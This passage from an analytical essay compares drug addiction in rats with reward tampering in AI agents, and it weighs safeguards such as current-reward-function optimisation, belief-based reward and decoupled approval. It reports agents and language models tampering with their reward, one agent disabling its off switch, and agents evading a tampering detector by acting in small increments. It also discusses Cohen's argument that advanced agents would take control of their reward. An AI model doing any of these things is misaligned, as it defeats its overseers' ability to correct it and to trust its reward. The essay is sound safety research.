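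Dopamine was released each time, yet the behaviour did not escalate indefinitely. Either these dopamine releases don't train the action as the theory says, or something opposes them. Dayan suggested that dopamine neurons the light didn't reach might fire less as the rat came to expect the stimulation, and so make up for those it did reach. Shizgal and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because dopamine neurons normally fire only three to five times a second, so their firing can't fall much further. If Dayan is right, learning could partly compensate for a drug's effect even when the drug acts directly on the neurons. Shizgal and colleagues recorded dopamine and behaviour together in only two rats, so this combined result needs repeating.

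*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* (Millard, Hoang et al., 2024) may explain why dopamine has looked like a prediction error in some experiments and a reward in others. Millard, Hoang and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons with light for one second at a time, at either 20 or 50 pulses a second. The slower rate is close to the neurons' firing rate during a natural prediction error, although a natural burst lasts only about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. The faster rate is higher than any natural firing rate and is typical of experiments in which animals work for stimulation.

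Eleven rats learned that one sound went with stimulation and another with sugar pellets, and then that one lever gave stimulation and another gave pellets. The number of presses required then rose from one to an average of five and then ten. All the rats kept working for pellets. The five rats in the 50-pulse group worked just as hard for stimulation, but the six in the 20-pulse group failed to keep up once it required more than a single press.

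The experimenters then played the sounds while the levers gave nothing. The pellet sound sent rats in both groups to the pellet lever. The stimulation sound sent the 50-pulse rats to the stimulation lever but had no such effect on the 20-pulse rats. A rat that goes to the matching lever must expect a particular outcome, so the 50-pulse stimulation had become a specific reward, as a particular food would be.

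The slow stimulation could still produce learning. In a blocking experiment with nine other rats, Millard and colleagues gave 20-pulse stimulation just as an expected food reward arrived, and the rats afterwards spent more time at the food port during the sound paired with the stimulation. The evidence is weak (p = 0.047 on a one-sided test), but it agrees with Steinberg's result. When the experimenters made the rats ill after they ate that food, the rats responded less to the sound, which means they had learned which food it predicted.

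This result fits poorly with Redish's model. An error that arrives with every lever press should raise the value of pressing each time, so the 20-pulse rats should have worked harder and harder. Instead, they lost interest when more presses were required. At natural rates, the dopamine seems to have taught rats which events follow which without making anything worth working for, somewhat like the value-free signal for habits in the tail of the striatum. At 50 pulses, it acted like R in the models.

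The difference may come from the timing of the spikes and the amount of dopamine released. In seven dopamine neurons, the two trains produced about the same number of spikes in a second, but the fast train's spikes were concentrated early. In three rats, the fast train also released more dopamine in the accumbens. Its peak did not differ from that of a food pellet, while the slow train's peak was lower.

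Millard and colleagues suggest that people may seek drugs for a specific sensory experience rather than because the drug has inflated the value of actions and cues. This is a guess, since no rat in their experiments received a drug. If it is correct, strongly dopamine-releasing drugs fit the false-reward view, and a learner should be able to predict them. Millard and colleagues cite earlier evidence that expectation regulates the dopamine released by high-frequency stimulation, as it does for other rewards. Shizgal's recordings, which show dopamine release at every stimulation, don't fit easily with that evidence.

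### An experiment that could decide it

The blocking experiments so far compared two groups at one point in training, but the accounts differ in how the light's value changes with further pairings. A more useful experiment would vary the number of pairings, say 20, 200 and 1,000, in rats that already fully expect the drug. It would need a control group that clearly learns about the light, which the nicotine experiment lacked. To separate the effect of the cue from that of a general baseline, some rats could receive the drug over a long period beforehand, in another place and without the tone.

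| Account | Light's value in rats that already expect the drug | Effect of a long drug history elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| False reward | Stays near zero | None |
| Drug term with floor | Rises by the same amount with each pairing | None |
| Rising baseline | Rises at first, then stops | Stops sooner |

Even a steady rise in the cue's value would not show that the drug's dopamine caused it, because a drug could keep a cue interesting in other ways. Experimenters could test the dopamine's role by using light to silence dopamine neurons briefly at each dose. If silencing them stopped the cue from gaining value but left the rats just as willing to take the drug, the drug would be adding to the prediction error. If silencing them made the drug itself less worth having, the dopamine would be part of the reward.

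## Whether the agent seeks the corruption, and which safeguards would work

Reward-tampering theory is about agents that interfere with their reward because doing so gets them more of it. Addiction might also develop in a learner that was not trying to change itself. A safeguard that removes the incentive to tamper does little for such a learner, because it had no such incentive.

### What a planner would gain

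An instrumental goal must be an event that the agent can bring about and that would raise its observed reward. To apply this test, suppose a planner is at the fork in the two-path example and knows exactly what the drug will do to it.

If the drug adds a false bonus of 0.5 to the observed reward, the drug path gives 1.5 and food gives 1, so the planner takes the drug on the first trip. If the drug instead adds to the prediction error, its observed reward stays at 1, and the planner has no reason to seek the false error, however large it is. A drug that rewrites a stored value or a habit also adds nothing to the observed reward, and only changes what the planner will choose later. A drug that makes the planner misread its situation usually lowers its reward, because the planner then chooses worse, unless the drug also fools the reward function, which is a case of input tampering.

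A learner without foresight can discover the drug only by chance. Suppose it already values food correctly at 0.9, initially values the drug path at 0, and tries the lower-valued path one time in ten.

| Drug effect | Planner that knows the effect | Learner without foresight |
|---|---|---|
| False bonus of 0.5 | Takes the drug on the first trip | Prefers the drug after 11 doses, or about 110 trips |
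| Drug term of 0.025, with floor | Has no reason to prefer the drug | Prefers the drug after 35 doses, or about 350 trips |

A learner that never tried the drug path would never acquire either preference. The planner is safe from the false error only as long as nothing else about the drug attracts it, because it may take the drug for a worthwhile ordinary reward and get the false error as a side effect.

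### Whether trained agents pursue reward

People disagree about whether trained agents would behave like this planner. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target, an argument that *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* also discusses. In the policy-gradient methods he has in mind, a reward makes the actions that led to it more likely. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at noticing and carrying rubbish, and nothing in the update requires it to care about the reward.

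The robot may later learn that a certain button delivers reward. It may also predict that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, so that less rubbish would reach the bin. Pressing would therefore be a mistake by its current goals. Turner thinks people refuse drugs for much the same reason. The theorems that guarantee an agent will find the reward-maximising policy assume that it tries everything, and a person who met that condition would end up seeking out cocaine, however far away it was. But Turner accepts that an agent that pressed the button by accident would become more likely to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do.

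Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make the contrary case in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Its makers send a large reward to show that something in the world pleases them, and the agent has to work out what that is. It may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. In the mirror worlds of the corrupted reward channel, too, two accounts of what is valuable fit the same data. An agent that takes the reward itself as its goal has an incentive to take control of the reward.

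Michael Cohen sets out the assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment. It must not start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that the reward signal is the goal, and must be able to test that hypothesis without giving up much. Cohen grants that some agents would not meet these conditions. For example, an agent that has only seen chessboards might well assume that winning is the goal, because that hypothesis is much simpler than one about a memory cell in a computer.

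Cohen argues against Turner's side with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must find out where the reward comes from and pursue it. So an agent that performs well across many settings must be able to pursue reward on purpose, and Cohen sees no reason why it would do so only in games. His opponents replied that people start a new game with expectations about what counts as success and update them as they play. Cohen thinks this describes the same behaviour in other words.

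Cohen's example shows that a capable agent can find out where reward comes from, but not that the agent wants reward for its own sake. A pharmacologist may know exactly how heroin produces its effects and have no wish to take it. The example is still evidence against the idea that agents will never think about reward. This matters for the instrumental-goal test because an agent has to notice an opportunity before it can use it.

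Both sides also appeal to the fact that most people don't spend their lives chasing dopamine. Cohen says this is because people are not pure reinforcement learners. They have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that appear before experience could have taught them, and instincts may protect them from some shortcuts, such as chewing food and spitting it out when full, which strikes people as pointless. *two notions of a goal* takes nearly the opposite view, that people are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.

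If dopamine carries the prediction error, most people could pursue reward without being interested in dopamine, so their lack of interest is weaker evidence than it looks. A learner that maximised its observed reward would not try to maximise its prediction error, which is zero for any reward it fully expects.

The dispute is mainly about false rewards. An agent built to plan for the highest observed reward, like the ones in Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, would seek a false reward, and Turner accepts this for idealised agents of that kind. An agent trained by reinforcement may or may not seek one. A false prediction error is much less disputed, because it can take hold even if the agent doesn't want it.

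### What trained agents have done

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested agents that could satisfy their own needs directly. In one task, the agent moved around a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It received a reward for finishing, and a further reward for relieving three needs: to see something new, to pick something up and to open something. Each need h started at 0.5 and grew slowly. The second reward was the fall in a total drive, D:

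$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}), \qquad D(h) = \sum_k h_k^2$$

The drive starts at 0.75. Relieving a need earns reward and letting it grow loses reward, so the net reward from relief cannot exceed 0.75 in an episode. Some agents also had an action that set all three needs to zero, like a drug that removes hunger without food.

The agent learned the door task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, it learned in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in 0 of 20 with it.

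A planner would not have failed in this way. Metoyer later calculated the rewards on 200 layouts of each task. On every layout, an agent that finished the task and used the reset once or twice could earn at least 1.46, while an agent that failed could earn no more than 0.75. Apart from the discounting and the needs left over at the end, the relief reward also comes close to the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved does not change the best policy. But a learner may never find that policy.

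This result doesn't show foresight, and it isn't a clear case of compulsion either, because the agents' choices stayed close to random. Metoyer calls it a failure of the learner rather than behavior the reward favored. A penalty of 0.1 per use of the reset got agents doing the door task again in every run where Metoyer tried it. On a smaller grid, a perfect planner would have stopped using the reset at a penalty of 0.035 or less. A learner may therefore need a stronger deterrent than a calculation of its incentives would suggest.

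Language models are different because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, so they could in principle plan to interfere with it without first discovering how by chance. Denison and colleagues (2024), whose work Metoyer cites, trained models on tasks they could game, and the models sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. This was rare, and the models are now old. The training had reinforced milder forms of gaming but not this one, so the models had at least extended a habit to a new situation. Some may also have predicted that tampering would increase their reward, but we can't tell from the act alone.

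Reinforcement is enough to explain the other findings, including the inflated marks that Africa and Ting's models gave themselves. Metoyer also reports a study in which Çağatan and Zhao gave language-model agents text versions of safety gridworlds. Training locked the agents into strategies that earned high reward locally before they had discovered safer ones. A little encouragement to vary their choices had no effect, and a lot made training unstable. Ognibene and colleagues' simulated addicts similarly got stuck on one option before exploring the others.

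*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes another route, in models whose reward comes from human preferences between answers. A bias can accompany real quality, for example when better answers also promote a brand. If people prefer those answers, the learned reward function may come to reward the bias, and training then strengthens it. The model does not need to know that it is in training. This resembles tampering in that the learner's own output has altered its reward function, but we need not assume that the model did it for the reward.

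A clean test of foresight would give an agent a button it had never pressed and vary only whether the agent knew that pressing it would raise its reward.

### How the safeguards compare

The table shows estimates of how well each safeguard would protect against the four faults. These are inferred from how the safeguards work, since their designers were not trying to prevent addiction.

| Safeguard | False reward | False error | Corrupted store | Misread situation |
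|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present reward function, ignoring later changes in choices | Depends on where the drug acts | No | No | No |
| Present reward function, anticipating those changes | Depends on where the drug acts | Avoids the drug if it foresees the effect | Avoids the drug if it foresees the effect | Avoids the drug if it foresees the effect |
| Direct learning of the intended reward | Yes, if it knows the drug distorts the evidence | No | No | Gives a reason to seek better information |
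| Belief-based reward | Only if the drug fools the senses | No | No | No |
| Decoupled approval | Yes, if the drug raises all scores equally | Yes, on the same condition | Slowly | No |

### Judging the future by the present reward function

A standard agent scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in force by then. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any of their own code, proposed in 2007 that the agent should use its present reward function throughout. With Θ standing for the function's settings, an agent planning at step k changes what it maximises:

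$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

In what Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores its plans with the reward function it has now. It gains nothing by changing that function later, because the changed version isn't used in the score.

Whether this safeguard stops a false reward depends on where the drug acts. If the drug changes the reward function or overwrites its output, the planner still values the drug path at 1 under its present function and has no reason to prefer it to food. If the drug falsifies the function's inputs, or the present function already overrates the drug, the planner expects 1.5 and takes the drug. An ordinary learner ends up with the same value in all of these cases, even though the safeguard works in only some of them. In a related criticism, Cohen expects such an agent to arrange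 for its reward function to receive whichever observations score highest.

Commenters on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* disagree about a similar proposal, to judge plans by the agent's current values. One argues that a cleaning robot would refuse to break its own camera, since less rubbish would get cleaned up. Another replies that the current values could themselves favour interfering with the reward. The second point is hard to avoid in addiction, because an agent that judges plans by its current values will choose the drug if the drug path already has a stored value of 3.4.

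There is a further complication. The agent scores its plans with today's function, but its later choices will follow the function it has by then. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways of handling this:

- An agent that anticipates the change in its choices has a reason to protect its present function. In the gridworld it keeps away from the user and the settings, and goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent that ignores the change plans as if its present function would guide all its later choices. It has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the settings, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended.

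In the gridworld, ignoring the change is better because the user's correction is good. With a drug, the change is harmful, so taking the change into account is better. Suppose the drug gives an ordinary reward of 1.2 and food gives 1. After 1,000 trips, food's reward rises to 2 for another 1,000. A planner chooses one path for the first 1,000 trips, then chooses by its stored values. The drug also has Redish's floor, with a drug term of 0.025. After 1,000 doses, the drug's stored value is about 3.5, while the value of the improved food can't rise above 1.8.

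| Choice for the first 1,000 trips | Total reward expected if ignoring later capture | Total reward expected if anticipating it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 1,200 + 2,000 = 3,200 | 1,200 + 1,200 = 2,400 |
| Food | 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 | 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000 |

These totals leave out discounting and exploratory trips. The agent that ignores its later capture takes the drug, expecting to switch to food when food improves, and ends up with 2,400. The agent that anticipates the capture chooses food. This is an inference from the two designs, which Everitt and colleagues do not apply to drugs. An agent that could mix the two paths could do slightly better by taking a few doses and stopping before capture, so anticipation protects it from capture without requiring complete abstinence.

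Some earlier results fit this inference. In Everitt and colleagues' work on self-modification, the ignorant agent took a dose that ruined its later choices, and the realistic agent refused it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the ignorant agent's risk as one of indifference, which fits because that agent did not seek the change but failed to account for it. In Langlois and Everitt's whisky test, the Q-learning agent drank the whisky and the empirical Sarsa agent did not. Everitt and colleagues suggest that methods like Q-learning may naturally ignore changes in their later choices, while some versions of Sarsa may anticipate them.

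Anticipating the change has a serious drawback once a drug has altered the agent's reward function. Suppose the altered function gives 1.5 for the drug and 1.2 for food, and a treatment would bring the drug back to 1. The agent foresees that it would choose food after treatment and lose 0.3 on every trip by its present function, so it avoids the treatment. An agent that ignores later changes would accept the treatment. Sarsa showed the same trade-off in experiments, where it avoided the whisky but also disabled its off switch.

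The anticipating agent must also know that its learning rule is faulty to avoid a false error. If it believes it will learn normally from each dose, it expects to notice when food becomes better and will take the drug like the other agent.

The guarantees assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. Everitt and colleagues note that if others can see the function, the agent may want to change it to show that it will cooperate. Someone who takes up drinking to be accepted by a group has a similar reason, and these designs do not remove it.

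### Learning the intended reward directly

A direct-learning agent treats the intended reward as unknown and uses what the user tells it as evidence. At least in principle, it has no separate implemented reward function to tamper with. In the gridworld, it goes to the user as soon as it can if it knows the user is trustworthy, and it disregards sources it knows to be unreliable.

Suppose an agent thinks that a drug is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and that food is worth 0.6. Something worth 1 normally produces a good signal nine times in ten, and something worth 0 does so one time in ten. After one good signal from the drug, the agent's probability that the drug is worth 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so it prefers the drug to food. If the agent knows that the drug produces a good signal whatever it is worth, its estimate stays at 0.5 and it chooses food.

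The protection therefore comes from the designer's assumptions about evidence. The agent can't learn these assumptions from data because it never observes the intended reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument exposes this weakness, since an agent left to work out for itself what a reward signal means can't rule out that the signal is the goal.

A false prediction error is a separate problem. The ideal direct learner calculates its values afresh, so it has no prediction error to corrupt. But Everitt and colleagues suggest that in practice designers may train a standard reinforcement learner on the inferred rewards. Redish's floor on the prediction error would still affect that learner, even if the inferred rewards were accurate. The method would also fail if a drug directly altered the agent's probabilities.

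Direct learning helps when the agent misreads its situation, because it gives the agent a reason to seek evidence about the intended reward, and so to tell a drug from a meal. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may go too far in seeking this evidence, for instance by forcibly interrogating the user.

In a variation, the agent pursues the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy from the start. In the gridworld, the safe policy goes to the user and stays there, so the agent works out that it would have come to value diamonds and collects them. The equivalent standard for a drug user is what they would value if they had never taken the drug. Ten years of use would not change that standard, which avoids one problem with relying on considered preferences. But the agent has to predict accurately what would have happened, and it may ignore a sound correction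 that it would not have received under the safe policy.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Bill Hibbard proposed belief-based reward to guard against input tampering. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of its raw observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens gets no reward for it, because it remembers taping the picture there and so still believes there is no diamond.

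A drinker with a belief-based reward function could remember that alcohol makes every listener look amused. The apparent amusement would then not change the drinker's beliefs or make the conversation more rewarding. But alcohol also affects judgement, and if the drinker sincerely believes the listener is amused, the reward rises.

The method also makes the reward depend on how the agent represents its situation, and Everitt and colleagues show how this can go wrong. One model of the world might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that returns the first number would return 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other, although nothing in the world has changed. In the odour experiments, rats that had taken cocaine represented the same task differently from other rats. A drug with a large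 enough effect of this kind could therefore corrupt a belief-based reward that had been working properly.

Cohen argues that the method is unworkable in general because it requires the agent to have a perfect model of its world. Everitt and colleagues require only that the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs and that the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it is making progress on the task. Even these weaker conditions may be hard for an artificial neural network to meet.

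These safeguards do not address a corrupted prediction error or a corrupted habit. With belief-based rewards, the learner could have exactly the right reward at every step and still raise the drug's value with each dose, because the drug would still distort the prediction error.

### Scoring actions the agent did not take

Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The agent takes one action and asks the user to score another, which it draws separately from the same policy. The score, called approval, already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent tries only to maximize approval at each step. It learns only about the action it asked about.

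Suppose the agent chooses food half the time and the drug half the time. The user gives food a score of 1 and the drug 0, but taking the drug adds 5 to the score the agent receives. If the agent learns from scores for its own actions, the drug gets 5 and food gets 1. With decoupled approval, the agent has taken the drug half the time when it asks about either action, so both average scores rise by 2.5, to 3.5 for food and 2.5 for the drug.

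| Action | User's approval | Score received when learning about its own action | Average score with decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Drug | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Food still leads by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that this kind of corruption cancels out on average in a policy-gradient learner if it adds the same amount to every score in a given state.

The test took place in the simulated world with physical blocks, and an episode counted as tampering if the score the agent observed ever differed from the true one by more than 10. An ordinary learner tampered in 78% of episodes and collected an average reward of 1.0. An agent trained with the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered in 6% and collected 13.7. An agent that learned from secure rewards also tampered in 6% and collected 14.8. An agent trained on approval without decoupling tampered in 18%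 and collected 13.4, so learning from approval accounted for most of the improvement. The figures are averages of two training runs. The approval scores came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, and a human user would be less accurate.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a detector and penalised the agent for tampering. The agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes, often without setting off the detector. A penalty for visible drug use might have the same weakness.

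Decoupling would protect against false reward from a drug that makes everything seem better, but not reliably against one that makes only the drug itself seem better. Uesato and colleagues call an action like taking the second kind of drug "self-aggrandizing" and acknowledge that it breaks their assumption. They hope the method can tolerate such actions if the agent rarely takes them, but have not proved it.

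This design might also protect a learner from a false error, which none of the other designs can do without foresight. The drug's surge arrives when the learner takes the drug, but the update applies to whichever action the learner asked about, so the surge reinforces food as much as the drug. Redish's floor would not favour the drug either, because it also applies to whichever action the learner asked about. Some updates made on the drug might teach the learner nothing, but those made without it would still favour food. This is an inference from the mathematics, and the brain doesn't seem to learn this way, since dopamine reinforces what the animal has just done.

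A corrupted habit would recover only slowly. The agent draws its questions from its own policy, so if it chooses food only once in 150 trips, it asks about food just as rarely. Asking about each option equally often would speed recovery. A misread situation would remain misread, because a learner that treats a meal and a drug as the same thing would average the user's approval of one with disapproval of the other.

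Cohen has a more general doubt about telling an agent how good its actions are. He argues that such an agent learns to do what a person would consider most promising, so it will be no more capable than an agent that imitates people. That may be acceptable if it avoids an addiction-like failure, but it limits where designers would use the method.

### Stopping the learning

As *two notions of a goal* points out, some artificial agents stop learning when their training ends, while people go on learning from everything they do. A false error can't build up a habit in an agent that no longer updates its values. Cohen notes that such agents also can't run experiments to find out whether the reward signal is their real goal. But he expects few developers to give up continued learning without a good reason, since it makes agents more capable.

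An agent that stops learning after a drug has corrupted its values or habits will keep the corruption permanently, because only further learning can correct it.
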